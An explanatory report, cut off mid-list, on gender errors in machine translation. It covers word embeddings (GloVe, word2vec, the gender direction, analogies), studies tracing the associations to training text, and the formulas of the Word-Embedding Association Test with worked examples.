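# Word embeddings, training text and gender errors in machine translation

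## What is a gendered translation error, and where do word embeddings come in?

Machine translation automatically converts text from one human language into another. A gendered translation error occurs when the output gives a person a gender that the source text contradicts, such as when an English sentence about a woman doctor becomes a Spanish sentence about a male doctor. People often also use the term when the source text leaves a person's gender open and the output assigns one by stereotype, making engineers men and nurses women. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) traces published accounts of these problems back to 2004, well before the current generation of systems.

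Word embeddings are one common explanation for these errors. A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. A computer program learns it from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text, the training corpus. The vectors pick up stereotypes along with meanings. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) gives an example in which "nurse" and "receptionist" are in one region, and "doctor" and "CEO" are in another. Translation systems contain embeddings, so these stereotypes could be why a system translates the nurse as a woman. However, evidence that embeddings contain stereotypes is not necessarily evidence that they cause translation errors.

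### How languages mark gender

Languages differ in how much a speaker must reveal about a person's gender. Turkish is what linguists call a genderless language. Its pronoun "o" means both "he" and "she", and only a few basic words, mostly for relatives, indicate gender. English marks gender on pronouns and a handful of nouns such as "actress", but "doctor", "friend" and "happy" have one form for everybody. In Spanish and Italian, which have grammatical gender, nouns, articles and adjectives also mark gender and must agree with each other.

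Savoldi and colleagues illustrate the difference with one sentence. "She is a good friend" and "He is a good friend" are both "O iyi bir arkadaş" in Turkish. In Spanish, the first is "Ella es una buena amiga" and the second is "Él es un buen amigo", so four of the five words change. Italian also marks gender, even when the English sentence has no pronoun. *Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation* (2023) gives two Italian translations of "The children are happy", "I bambini sono contenti" and "Le bambine sono contente", and nothing in the English sentence indicates which to choose.

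Translation into Turkish therefore loses information about gender, while translation out of Turkish, or from English into Spanish, requires information that the source text may not contain. *Translate With Care* (2025) describes this problem in translation from genderless languages into English, where "o" in a sentence about a doctor or a nurse normally has to become "he" or "she". Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never states the cook's gender in her novel *Rebecca*. Savoldi and colleagues recount that translators into five languages with grammatical gender had to choose, and that some made the cook a man and others a woman.

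### When the source gives a gender, and when it does not

In the sentence "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", the word "she" is a gender cue. It shows that the mechanic is a woman, so a Spanish translation should use "la mecánica". If "she" is changed to "they", the sentence no longer indicates the mechanic's gender, but the Spanish article and noun must still be masculine or feminine.

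In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) turn this contrast into two requirements. When there is a cue, an unbiased system should give the correctly gendered translation a higher probability than the incorrectly gendered one. When there is no cue, it should be less certain, and ideally it would give the Spanish articles "el" and "la" equal probabilities. A system can meet one requirement and fail the other. In their tests, systems that translated accurately were not always appropriately uncertain, and debiasing (altering a system to weaken its gender associations) affected cued and ambiguous sentences differently.

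A source sentence can show that a translation's gender is wrong only if it contains a gender cue. If the source calls someone "she" and the translation makes that person a man, the translation is wrong, whatever anyone thinks about stereotypes or fairness. For sentences without a cue, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) write in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* that there is "no notion of correctness". People still object to the choices that systems make in those sentences.

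The objection is to the pattern across many translations. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the English phrase "the actor", which can be translated into French as "l'acteur" or "l'actrice". Either is valid, and neither is biased in isolation. Across thousands of such choices, however, one occupation can be nearly always masculine and another nearly always feminine. Calling this pattern a bias requires a standard of comparison, and the paper uses both an equal split between the genders and the actual share of men and women in each job. These standards can conflict, since a system that matched the labour statistics for plumbers would be far from an equal split. In some cases the outputs fail both. Most of the systems tested used the masculine for secretaries in French more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of the people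 doing that work in France in 2023 were women.

Savoldi and colleagues distinguish harm to how a group is portrayed, as when translations leave women out or show them mainly in less prestigious jobs, from worse service for users. For example, a woman who machine-translates her own biography and gets masculine job titles has to spend time on corrections that a man would not need to make.

Still, the case against a pattern of gender choices is weaker than the case against a translation that contradicts a pronoun in the source, because it depends on a judgement about what the distribution ought to be. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues acknowledge that human writers also often use masculine forms for people of unknown gender. Savoldi and colleagues, citing the researcher Su Lin Blodgett, want evidence that a given statistical preference maps onto a harmful association or a worse service,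 since a preference is not automatically a harm. Translation systems can partly avoid the problem by offering both forms. Since 2018, Google Translate has given feminine and masculine versions for some ambiguous single words, such as "professor" translated into Italian.

### Stereotype errors and the masculine default

A wrong or unsupported gender can have two explanations, which are easy to confuse. A stereotype error matches the usual association of the occupation. In an example from Manna and colleagues, ChatGPT in September 2025 translated "housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine "la governante", although the English sentence used the pronoun "he". The masculine default is the tendency to use masculine forms whatever the occupation or cue. The French secretaries are an example, since they became men even though the usual association would have made them women.

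Some errors fit both explanations. Alongside the housekeeper, Manna and colleagues show a farmer who is "she" in the English sentence but "il contadino", a man, in the Italian. They present both as cases in which a stereotype overrode the pronoun. But because farming is stereotypically male, a system would write "il contadino" whether it followed occupational stereotypes or made everybody masculine. Only cases in which the two tendencies would produce different translations can distinguish them. The male housekeeper who becomes a woman suggests a stereotype, since a masculine default would have kept him male. The example of the French secretaries suggests a masculine default instead.

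The criticism of the masculine default goes back to the historian of science Londa Schiebinger, who in 2014 ran an interview with herself through a commercial translation system. The system repeatedly called her "he", although the text mentioned several times that she was a woman. Occupational stereotypes may have played some part. Distinguishing them from the masculine default matters for understanding the role of embeddings, because an association between "nurse" and "she" could explain why nurses become women in translation but does not obviously explain why secretaries become men.

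### Inside a translation system

Most current systems descend from the Transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. In their version, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. An example from *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) illustrates these steps. The English sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", and a correct Spanish translation begins "La doctora". The paper introduced WinoMT, a test set of 3,888 English sentences in which a pronoun fixes the gender of a person named by occupation.

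The system first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units it reads and writes. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one may consist of several. For English and German, Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens.

The system next uses an embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. It looks up the row for "doctor" and gets a vector, which has 512 numbers in this model. The row is the same in every sentence, whether the doctor is a man or a woman, so the embedding is called static. A Transformer learns its own table, along with all its other numbers, while it trains on pairs of sentences and their translations, so its vectors are not necessarily the ones that researchers have examined in stand-alone collections of embeddings. The system also adds a second vector that records the token's position in the sentence.

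The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (six in the original encoder) that mix in context using an operation called attention. For each position, the layer computes how well that position matches every other one, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and forms a weighted sum of vectors. If "her" gets a large weight at the position of "doctor", information about the pronoun enters the vector for "doctor", but this gender cue can also fail to get through. After several layers, that vector depends on the whole sentence and is called a contextual embedding.

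Finally, the decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it draws on the encoder's vectors and on the tokens already written, and produces a vector g. It compares g with a stored vector v for every token in the vocabulary, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives each token a score, v · g, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts scores into probabilities:

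p(token) = exp(v · g) / sum of exp(v′ · g) over all tokens v′ in the vocabulary

In Spanish the article comes before the noun, so the choice between "El" and "La" often settles the gender before the system gets to "doctor" or "doctora". A small difference in score at this point can produce a strong pattern in the translations. If only "El" and "La" are possible and "El" scores 0.2 higher, the formula gives "El" a probability of about 55%, but a system that always picks the most probable token will write "El" every time. Savoldi and colleagues cite a related finding from 2020 that beam search, a common method of picking the output, skews towards the more frequent masculine pronouns, whereas random sampling does not.

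### Three embedding tables, or fewer

So far, this report has used "embedding" for more than one thing. An encoder-decoder system stores a vector for each token in three places, and *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* treats each as a separate place to try to remove gender associations.

| Embedding table | What it stores | Its part in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | A vector for each source-language token | Supplies the starting vectors for "doctor", "nurse" and "her" |
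| Decoder input | A vector for each target-language token | Turns "La", once written, back into numbers for the next step |
| Decoder output | The vector v behind each candidate's score | Determines, together with g, how "El" and "La" rank |

The three tables can be the same. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, observed that when words are split into pieces, English and French share up to 90% of the pieces. They therefore merged all three tables into one, which shrank their English-French system from 168 million numbers to 80 million with no loss of translation quality. Vaswani and colleagues adopted the same sharing. In such a system, any change to the input vectors also changes the output vectors, so it affects both what the encoder receives and how the decoder scores its candidates.

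Large language models such as ChatGPT also translate. Most of them have a decoder but no encoder, a design that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe as dominant for language models in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Decoder-only* that the instruction, the source sentence and the translation form one sequence, which a single network continues token by token. Both languages therefore share one input table, and the output table may be the same table or a separate one.

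A decoder-only model also handles gender cues differently, because each position can draw only on the text before it. In the example, "doctor" precedes "her", so the vector at "doctor" cannot contain information about the pronoun, as an encoder's vector could. The model can still use the cue, since the whole English sentence is available by the time it writes "El" or "La", but it has to connect the pronoun with the doctor at that later stage. A result about embeddings in one design may therefore not apply to the other.

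Embeddings lie on the path from the source sentence to the translation, but that alone does not show that the stereotype enters there. The layers between the embedding tables learn from the same training corpus and could acquire the same associations on their own, and the method of picking tokens can exaggerate any existing preference.

### Measuring the inside and the outside

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways researchers measure bias. An intrinsic measure scores a model's internal representations. The most common is the Word-Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words lie to two other sets. An extrinsic measure scores what a system does in a task, such as how often it gets the doctor's gender wrong in Spanish.

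Tests of a model's internal representations and tests of its outputs can disagree. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined how several language models internally represent a user's expertise. Gender, race and socioeconomic status shifted that representation even in cases where tests of the models' outputs found no difference between groups. The researchers could also change the outputs by manipulating the representation directly, so the shifts can affect what the models write.

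Much of the work on debiasing embeddings depends on the disputed inference that stereotyped associations in the embeddings produce stereotyped behaviour. If they do, a lower intrinsic bias score should mean fewer errors when the embeddings are used. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote that this relationship "has been assumed, but not confirmed".

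## How does "nurse" come to sit near "she" in an embedding?

A program learns an embedding from text that has no labels marking "nurse" as a job or "she" as a word for women. GloVe, a widely used method, works directly on counts of neighbouring words, so researchers can trace a stereotype from the text to the vectors.

### From counts to vectors

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts with a table that records how often each word k appears within a few words of each word i in the training corpus. Dividing this count, X(i,k), by the number of all words found near i gives P(k | i), the chance that a randomly chosen neighbour of i is k.

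The rate at which one word appears near another is hard to interpret on its own, because some words are common everywhere. Pennington and colleagues illustrate this with "ice" and "steam" in a corpus of 6 billion tokens. "Water" appears often near both words and "fashion" rarely appears near either, so neither helps to tell ice from steam. The ratio of the two rates is more useful. "Solid" is 8.9 times as frequent near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is 0.085 times as frequent, while the ratios for "water" (1.36) and "fashion" (0.96) are close to one.

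They therefore wanted the difference between two word vectors to reflect this ratio. Each word gets two vectors, w for its role as the central word and c for its role as a neighbour. The aim is that

(w_ice − w_steam) · c_solid ≈ log [ P(solid | ice) / P(solid | steam) ]

This holds if the dot product of any central word i and neighbour k equals the logarithm of the rate, which is log X(i,k) minus the logarithm of the total for i. That total is the same whichever neighbour one looks at, so a single number b_i can stand in for it. A matching number b′_k for the neighbour makes the two roles symmetrical, and the result is the GloVe relation:

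w_i · c_k + b_i + b′_k ≈ log X(i,k)

Training starts from random numbers and adjusts the vectors and the word-specific terms until the two sides of the equation are close across the table. Pairs that never occur together, which make up 75–95% of the table, have no influence. A pair that occurs 10 times has a weight of about 0.18, and the weight reaches its maximum of 1 at 100 occurrences.

The word-specific terms remove overall frequency from the geometry. Suppose that two words appear in the same contexts in the same proportions, but one is twice as common. Every count in the more common word's row of the table is then twice as large, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to every logarithm in that row. Raising that word's term b by 0.69 accounts for the whole difference, so the two words can have the same vector. The vectors then describe how much more or less often two words occur together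 than expected from their frequencies. In practice the separation is approximate, because training does not force b to equal the logarithm of a word's frequency.

### A worked example

Take an invented corpus in which "she" occurs 10,000 times and "he" 20,000 times. Subtracting the GloVe relation for "he" from the one for "she" gives, for the neighbour "nurse":

(w_she − w_he) · c_nurse ≈ log [ X(she,nurse) / X(he,nurse) ] − (b_she − b_he)

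If "she" occurs near "nurse" 90 times and "he" 30 times, the first term is log 3, or 1.10. "She" is half as common as "he", so b_she is 0.69 lower than b_he if the word-specific terms fully reflect frequency. The result is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79. Comparing rates gives the same number. "Nurse" is near 0.90% of the occurrences of "she" and 0.15% of the occurrences of "he", a sixfold ratio whose logarithm is 1.79.

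| Word | Times near "she" | Times near "he" | Rate for "she" | Rate for "he" | Log ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 90 | 30 | 0.90% | 0.15% | +1.79 |
| engineer | 10 | 80 | 0.10% | 0.40% | −1.39 |
| cook | 40 | 60 | 0.40% | 0.30% | +0.29 |

"Cook" appears near "he" more often than near "she", by 60 to 40, but its embedding sits slightly towards "she". This is because "he" is twice as common as "she" overall, so we would expect about 67 of the 100 pronouns near "cook" to be "he", and only 60 are.

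A word's vector can therefore be closer to "she" even when "he" is the more likely pronoun. A translation system learns to predict the words that occur, so in a corpus like this one it would do better to guess "he" for a cook. "She" would become more likely only if the log ratio exceeded 0.69. The word-specific terms largely remove the overall surplus of masculine words from the vectors, so an association score computed on the vectors would miss that surplus, which is one plausible source of the masculine default.

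### Close without appearing together

GloVe relates a central word's vector to a neighbour's vector, but researchers usually compare two central-word vectors by their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point the same way. These vectors are similar when their words have similar rows in the co-occurrence table. "Nurse" can end up near "she" because both occur near words such as "her" and "mother", even if the two rarely occur together.

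This indirect route makes embeddings differ from a simple count of word pairs. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention a nurse's gender only when it is unusual. A count of those phrases would make "nurse" a masculine word, but in the embedding the researchers studied, it is closer to the words for women.

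Neither method distinguishes who is doing what in a sentence. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which counts as a pairing of a male word with "doctor" although the doctor's gender is unknown. The table behind an embedding includes such pairings too, so an association between "doctor" and "he" may partly reflect male patients.

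The other common method, word2vec, moves through the text and trains vectors to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, without building a table. Pennington and colleagues showed that grouping repeated word pairs lets the training objective of the second variant, skip-gram, be rewritten in terms of the same co-occurrence counts. The basic account therefore also applies to word2vec, which produced the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined.

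### The gender direction

That embedding came from Google News articles and has 300 numbers per word. If "she" and "he" differ mainly in gender, then subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" should give a direction from masculine to feminine. A single pair is unreliable, because words can have other uses. "Man" can be an exclamation or a verb, and "grandfather" can also be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation.

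Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, among them "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". They calculated the difference between the two words' vectors in each pair, then looked for the single direction that best accounted for all ten differences (the first principal component). It explained most of the variation, far more than the first principal component of ten random vectors would. They called it the gender direction and introduced it partly so that they could remove it from embeddings.

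A word's position along such a line is its gender score. On the simpler line from "he" to "she", the occupations at the feminine end were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those at the masculine end were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". The researchers asked ten US crowd workers per occupation whether it was stereotypically male or female, and the workers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the positions. The occupations fell in a similar order in a GloVe embedding built from web pages (rank correlation 0.81), so the pattern does not depend on one corpus or one algorithm.

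The effect is smaller than the lists suggest. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine similarity with the gender direction was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random directions in a 300-dimensional space. The direction in which each occupation leans is more informative than the average size of the effect.

The direction is also an imperfect measure of gender as a concept, because a word's position along it depends on the words used around it and may not match its meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" lies on the feminine side, though less far along than "female". They suggest that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the reason.

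### What the analogies show

The best-known evidence from this work is a set of analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", the usual procedure takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and finds the nearest word, which is "queen". With "computer programmer" in place of "king", the same procedure returns "homemaker".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a more systematic method that does not require anyone to choose the occupation. It searches for pairs of words whose difference is nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he", and keeps only pairs in which the two words are fairly close to each other. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 top-scoring pairs. At least half of the workers considered 29 pairs stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon" or "sewing" and "carpentry", and 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

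The analogies show that some differences between occupations run parallel to the difference between the pronouns, but not that the embedding places women closer to homemaking than to programming. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, noticed that the usual analogy code never returns a word from the question, so even an unbiased embedding cannot produce "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor".

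Nissim and colleagues changed the code so that it could return a word from the question itself. For "he is to doctor as she is to ...", the usual procedure had returned "nurse", and it now returned "doctor". In the famous analogy, "homemaker" became "computer programmer". The systematic method returned "nurse" for the pronoun question with and without the restrictions, but its answers did depend on other settings. Given "man", "woman" and "doctor", it returned "midwife" with the original settings and "gynecologist" with a larger vocabulary. The original cut-off of 50,000 words had narrowly excluded "gynecologist". A gynaecologist is a doctor whose patients are women, so that answer may have nothing to do with who does the job.

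The objection has a limit, because lifting the ban also breaks analogies that have nothing to do with stereotypes. The procedure then often returns "man is to king as woman is to king", and its accuracy on a standard test falls from 74% to 21%. This is probably because the step from "man" to "woman" is short compared with the distance between most words, so the nearest word is the one the program started from. Getting "doctor" back is therefore weak evidence that an embedding is unbiased, just as getting "nurse" was weak evidence of how biased it is. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases but argue that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

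### The link to who does which job

A better test compares the embedding with data from outside it. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used US census figures on the share of women in each occupation. They measured the distance from each occupation's vector to the average vector of words for women and to the average vector of words for men. The difference between the two distances was the occupation's gender score.

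In the Google News embedding, the share of women in each occupation in 2015 accounted for about half of the variation in these scores (r² = 0.499). Occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women had scores close to zero. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) found a similar relationship for 62 British occupations in a GloVe embedding, with a correlation of 0.57.

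Garg and colleagues studied change over time using nine embeddings, one for each decade of American books and other texts from the 1910s to the 1990s. The average score of the occupations leaned towards men throughout, but moved steadily closer to zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered these occupations. The scores of individual occupations matched their share of women less closely than in Google News. A single formula for all decades accounted for about 24% of the variation, and letting the formula change each decade raised this only to about 30%, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in every decade.

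In the historical embeddings, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men in every decade, which the labour market also does not explain. In a preprint with the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) tested more directly whether the scores follow the workforce or the stereotype, using the crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. Separately, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores and the real shares of women for 41%. When both were in the same regression, only the ratings still predicted the scores significantly.

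This suggests that embeddings reflect what people associate with a job more than who does it. The two are closely related, so a regression cannot fully separate their effects, and the crowd workers may not represent the US population. Still, the result weakens one possible defence of the scores, that they only reflect labour statistics.

Individual occupations can also get misleading gender associations for reasons unrelated to either. In the embedding that Sutton and colleagues used, "secretary" was among the most masculine occupations. The embedding was trained on Wikipedia and newswire text, where the word often refers to a government minister or the head of an organisation, and a static embedding has one vector for all senses of a word. A translation system with such a vector might translate secretaries as men even without a masculine default.

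### Tracing an association to particular articles

Comparisons with census figures show a correlation between text and society, but not which parts of the text account for it. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) asked how an embedding would change if a given document had never been in the corpus. Retraining without the document is not feasible when it has to be done once for each of more than a million documents, so they worked out a formula that estimates how the vectors in a GloVe embedding would shift if the document's counts were subtracted from the table of word co-occurrences.

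Their main corpus was 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, with almost a billion words. They measured bias with WEAT, comparing how closely eight science words and eight arts words were associated with words for men and women. In the original embeddings, the science words were more closely associated with men and the arts words with women, giving a score of 1.14.

The researchers then checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and training new embeddings on the rest. The estimates and the actual scores agreed almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985). Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most, about 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the score, so that science was now associated more with women. Removing 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference. The selection also worked for word2vec, where removing the 10,000 most influential articles reduced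 the score from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on analogy questions.

Most of the influential articles were unsurprising. For example, obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association between science and men, while an article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained synonyms of the 16 science and arts words but none of the words themselves, which confirms that indirect connections matter. In a smaller Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten articles selected by the new formula lowered the score by 40%, compared with 4% for the ten selected by a simpler count-based method.

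These experiments change the text and measure the result, so they are stronger evidence of cause than the census comparisons. They show that the text produces the association in the embedding. None of them tested translation, and the target words were school subjects and scientific terms rather than occupations.

Brunet and colleagues found that many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", each the rarest word in its list. A rare word's vector is based on few occurrences, so a few articles can move it a long way, and the score is an average over only a few words. Part of the reversal therefore reflects a weakness of the score, and the 0.07% figure does not mean that a handful of articles contain nearly all the stereotypes in the newspaper. Someone could exploit this weakness to make an embedding look less biased than it is.

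### Grammatical gender in Spanish and German

Unlike English, Spanish gives even words for objects a gender, such as the feminine "mesa" (table) and the masculine "libro" (book). "Mesa" and "mujer" (woman) both appear after "la" and beside adjectives such as "pequeña" (small), while "libro" and "hombre" (man) appear with "el" and "pequeño". Since words with similar neighbours get similar vectors, "mesa" should move closer to "mujer" and "libro" closer to "hombre", although nobody holds a gender stereotype about tables or books.

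A gender direction from "hombre" to "mujer" would therefore mix the difference between men and women with the difference between masculine and feminine grammar. "Enfermera" (female nurse) would lean towards "mujer" for both reasons, and also because the word refers to a woman by definition. A fairer check is whether "enfermera" leans further towards "mujer" than feminine nouns for objects do, or whether the masculine "enfermero" appears with feminine words more often than other masculine job titles do.

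German has the same difficulty in a less regular form. "Die Person" is feminine even when the person is a man, and "das Mädchen" (the girl) is neuter. The article "der" goes with masculine nouns when they are the subject of a sentence, but also with feminine nouns in other positions, so it distinguishes the genders less clearly than Spanish "el" and "la" do.

Grammatical gender can also distort comparisons between languages. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* reports association tests on Wikipedia text in 82 languages, with word lists translated from English. The tests compare topics such as career with family and science with arts. In Spanish, "ciencia" and "familia" are both feminine nouns, which could affect the scores regardless of what Spanish speakers think about women in science. Translation also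 requires some of this gender information. A system that writes Spanish has to use "la" with "mesa", so a strong gender component in its Spanish vectors is not necessarily a fault.

### Turkish, without gendered pronouns

Turkish is the opposite case, because it has no grammatical gender and uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". *How Syntax, Semantics, and Morphology Shape Language Inequality* (Duygu Research, 2025) explains that Turkish therefore has no "she" and "he" pair to use, and that speakers often leave the pronoun out anyway. The study it summarizes, *Gender Bias in Turkish Word Embeddings* (Altinok, 2024), used "kadın" (woman) and "erkek" (man) instead, and scored every word by its position between them.

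Altinok trained embeddings on 20 billion words of Turkish web text and on two smaller collections of academic and medical writing. In the web embedding, the feminine occupations included nurse, midwife, nanny, florist and hairdresser, while the masculine ones included doctor, engineer, professor, pharmacist and tailor. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so an embedding can pick up occupational stereotypes without gendered pronouns.

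First names may be one link between "nurse" and "she", since most of the feminine nouns in the web embedding were women's names. Names carry information about gender in English too. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) grouped American first names purely by the similarity of their vectors, and the groups differed by gender as well as by race and age.

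Altinok found that 87% of the web vocabulary leaned towards "erkek", with almost the same proportion in the academic and medical text. This is weaker evidence than the list of occupations because the score depends on a single pair of words. Any difference between them unrelated to gender stereotypes, such as one having a broader range of uses, could tilt the whole vocabulary. Some results look like the product of such a tilt. For example, the word for "with you" came out feminine, while the other forms of the personal pronouns came out masculine. The published description of the score also contains a slip. As written, it would give feminine words positive values, but it treats positive values as masculine. The words listed under each gender suggest that the labels are the right way round.

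The study also found that suffixes can move a word across the line between masculine and feminine. "Kitap" (book) is masculine and "kitaplar" (books) is feminine, and many other plurals shift in the same direction. Altinok attributes this to an association between women and community. The cause could be more mechanical, because these embeddings build a word's vector partly from short strings of letters. Plurals in "-lar" share some of these strings, and if those strings lean slightly feminine, they would move any word near the midpoint to the feminine side.

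For translation from Turkish, the occupations matter more than the suffixes. "Hemşire" (nurse) is associated more with women than with men in the Turkish web text alone, so a system could learn the association from the source language, without any English "she" or "he".

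## What does the Word-Embedding Association Test measure, and what did it find?

If a gender score depends on a single pair of words, a peculiarity of either word can distort it, as may have happened in Altinok's Turkish embeddings. The Word-Embedding Association Test (WEAT) reduces this risk by using lists of words. It adapts a test from psychology, and its original word lists also come from psychology.

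### A test of reaction times

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to measure attitudes that people may be unaware of or unwilling to admit. Its first experiment included an attitude that few people would hide, a preference for flowers over insects.

Thirty-two students sorted words on a computer using two keys. They practised separating flower names from insect names, and pleasant words such as "happy" from unpleasant ones such as "rotten". The experimenters then mixed the two tasks. In one version, flowers shared a key with pleasant words and insects shared a key with unpleasant words. In the other, insects shared a key with pleasant words. People respond faster when they already associate the words that share a key, so the difference in speed between the two versions indicates the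 strength of the association.

Psychologists often report such a result as an effect size, Cohen's d, which here is the difference between the average response times in the two versions (on a logarithmic scale), divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect for flowers and insects was 1.35. The measure is relative, so it does not show whether someone likes flowers or only dislikes them less than insects.

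### From reaction times to cosine similarities

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) replaced response times with cosine similarity. They assumed that two words a person pairs quickly should have vectors that point in similar directions.

The test needs four lists of words. Two lists of target words, X and Y, represent the concepts to compare, such as "programmer" and "engineer" against "nurse" and "librarian". Two lists of attribute words, A and B, provide the contrast, such as words for men against words for women. Many words have several meanings, and averaging over a list reduces the resulting noise.

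The association of a single target word w is the difference between two mean cosine similarities:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If A contains the words for men, a positive value means that w is closer, on average, to those words. The test statistic compares the totals for the two target lists:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

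A difference between the lists could still be an accident of how the vectors happen to lie in the embedding space, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) points out. WEAT therefore includes a permutation test. It pools all the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and recalculates S each time:

p = share of these divisions in which S is greater than it is for the real lists

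Sixteen words can be split into two lists of eight in 12,870 ways. A small p-value means that very few of these splits separate the words as strongly as the original lists do.

Finally, the effect size d expresses the difference between the lists in standard deviations:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

### A worked example

Suppose two stereotypically male jobs have associations of 0.4 and 0.2, and two stereotypically female jobs have associations of −0.3 and −0.1. The means are 0.3 and −0.2, which differ by 0.5. The population standard deviation of the four values is 0.269, so d is 0.5 / 0.269, or about 1.86.

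The highest possible value of d is 2. The variance of all the target words together is the variance within the lists plus the square of half the difference between their means. In the example this is 0.01 + 0.0625 = 0.0725, whose square root is 0.269. If all the words within each list had the same association, the variance within the lists would be zero, the standard deviation would be half the difference between the means, and d would be 2.

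The effect size, d, therefore measures how cleanly the two lists separate, which differs from how far apart they are. The table shows how d changes when the associations change in two simple ways.

| Case | Male-typed jobs | Female-typed jobs | Difference of means | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original associations | 0.4, 0.2 | −0.3, −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.269 | 1.86 |
| Every association halved | 0.2, 0.1 | −0.15, −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.135 | 1.86 |
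| 0.4 added to every association | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.269 | 1.86 |

Halving every association halves both the difference and the standard deviation, so d stays the same. A large d can therefore come from a very small gap in cosine similarity. The usual form of Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups and has no upper limit. That spread is 0.1 here, which would give an effect size of 5. The two versions give similar values for small effects but very different values for large ones, so the conventional labels are of little use for interpreting a WEAT score of 1.5 or 1.8.

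Adding 0.4 to every association also leaves d unchanged, although all four jobs are now closer to the words for men. WEAT measures only the contrast between the target lists, so d would be zero if both lists leaned equally towards men. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) gives an example in which "secretary" and "engineer" have the same relative similarity to "he" and "she", and the test reports no bias whatever that similarity is. WEAT would therefore miss a general lean towards masculine words, which might contribute to the masculine default. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) argues that WEAT can confirm that a particular stereotype is present but cannot show that an embedding has none.

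The permutation test is of little use with so few words. Four words allow only six divisions, and the real one gives the largest S. The formula counts only divisions with a larger S, so it gives a p-value of 0. Counting the real division as one of the six would give 0.17, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

### The tests and their results

Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to a GloVe embedding that its developers had already trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, with 300 numbers per word. This meant they could not adjust the training to get a particular result, and their findings applied to vectors that real applications might use. To avoid choosing words that favored a particular result, they took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, leaving out some names that were too rare in the web text.

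They began with flowers and insects, where the expected answer is uncontroversial. Each list had 25 words, and the effect size was 1.50 in the expected direction. Three further tests concerned gender, with eight words in each list:

- **Career and family.** The targets were men's names such as "John" and "Paul" and women's names such as "Amy" and "Joan". The attributes were career words such as "salary" and "office" and family words such as "home" and "wedding".
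- **Mathematics and the arts.** The targets were words such as "algebra" and "geometry", and "poetry" and "dance". The attributes were words for men and women, including "he" and "she".
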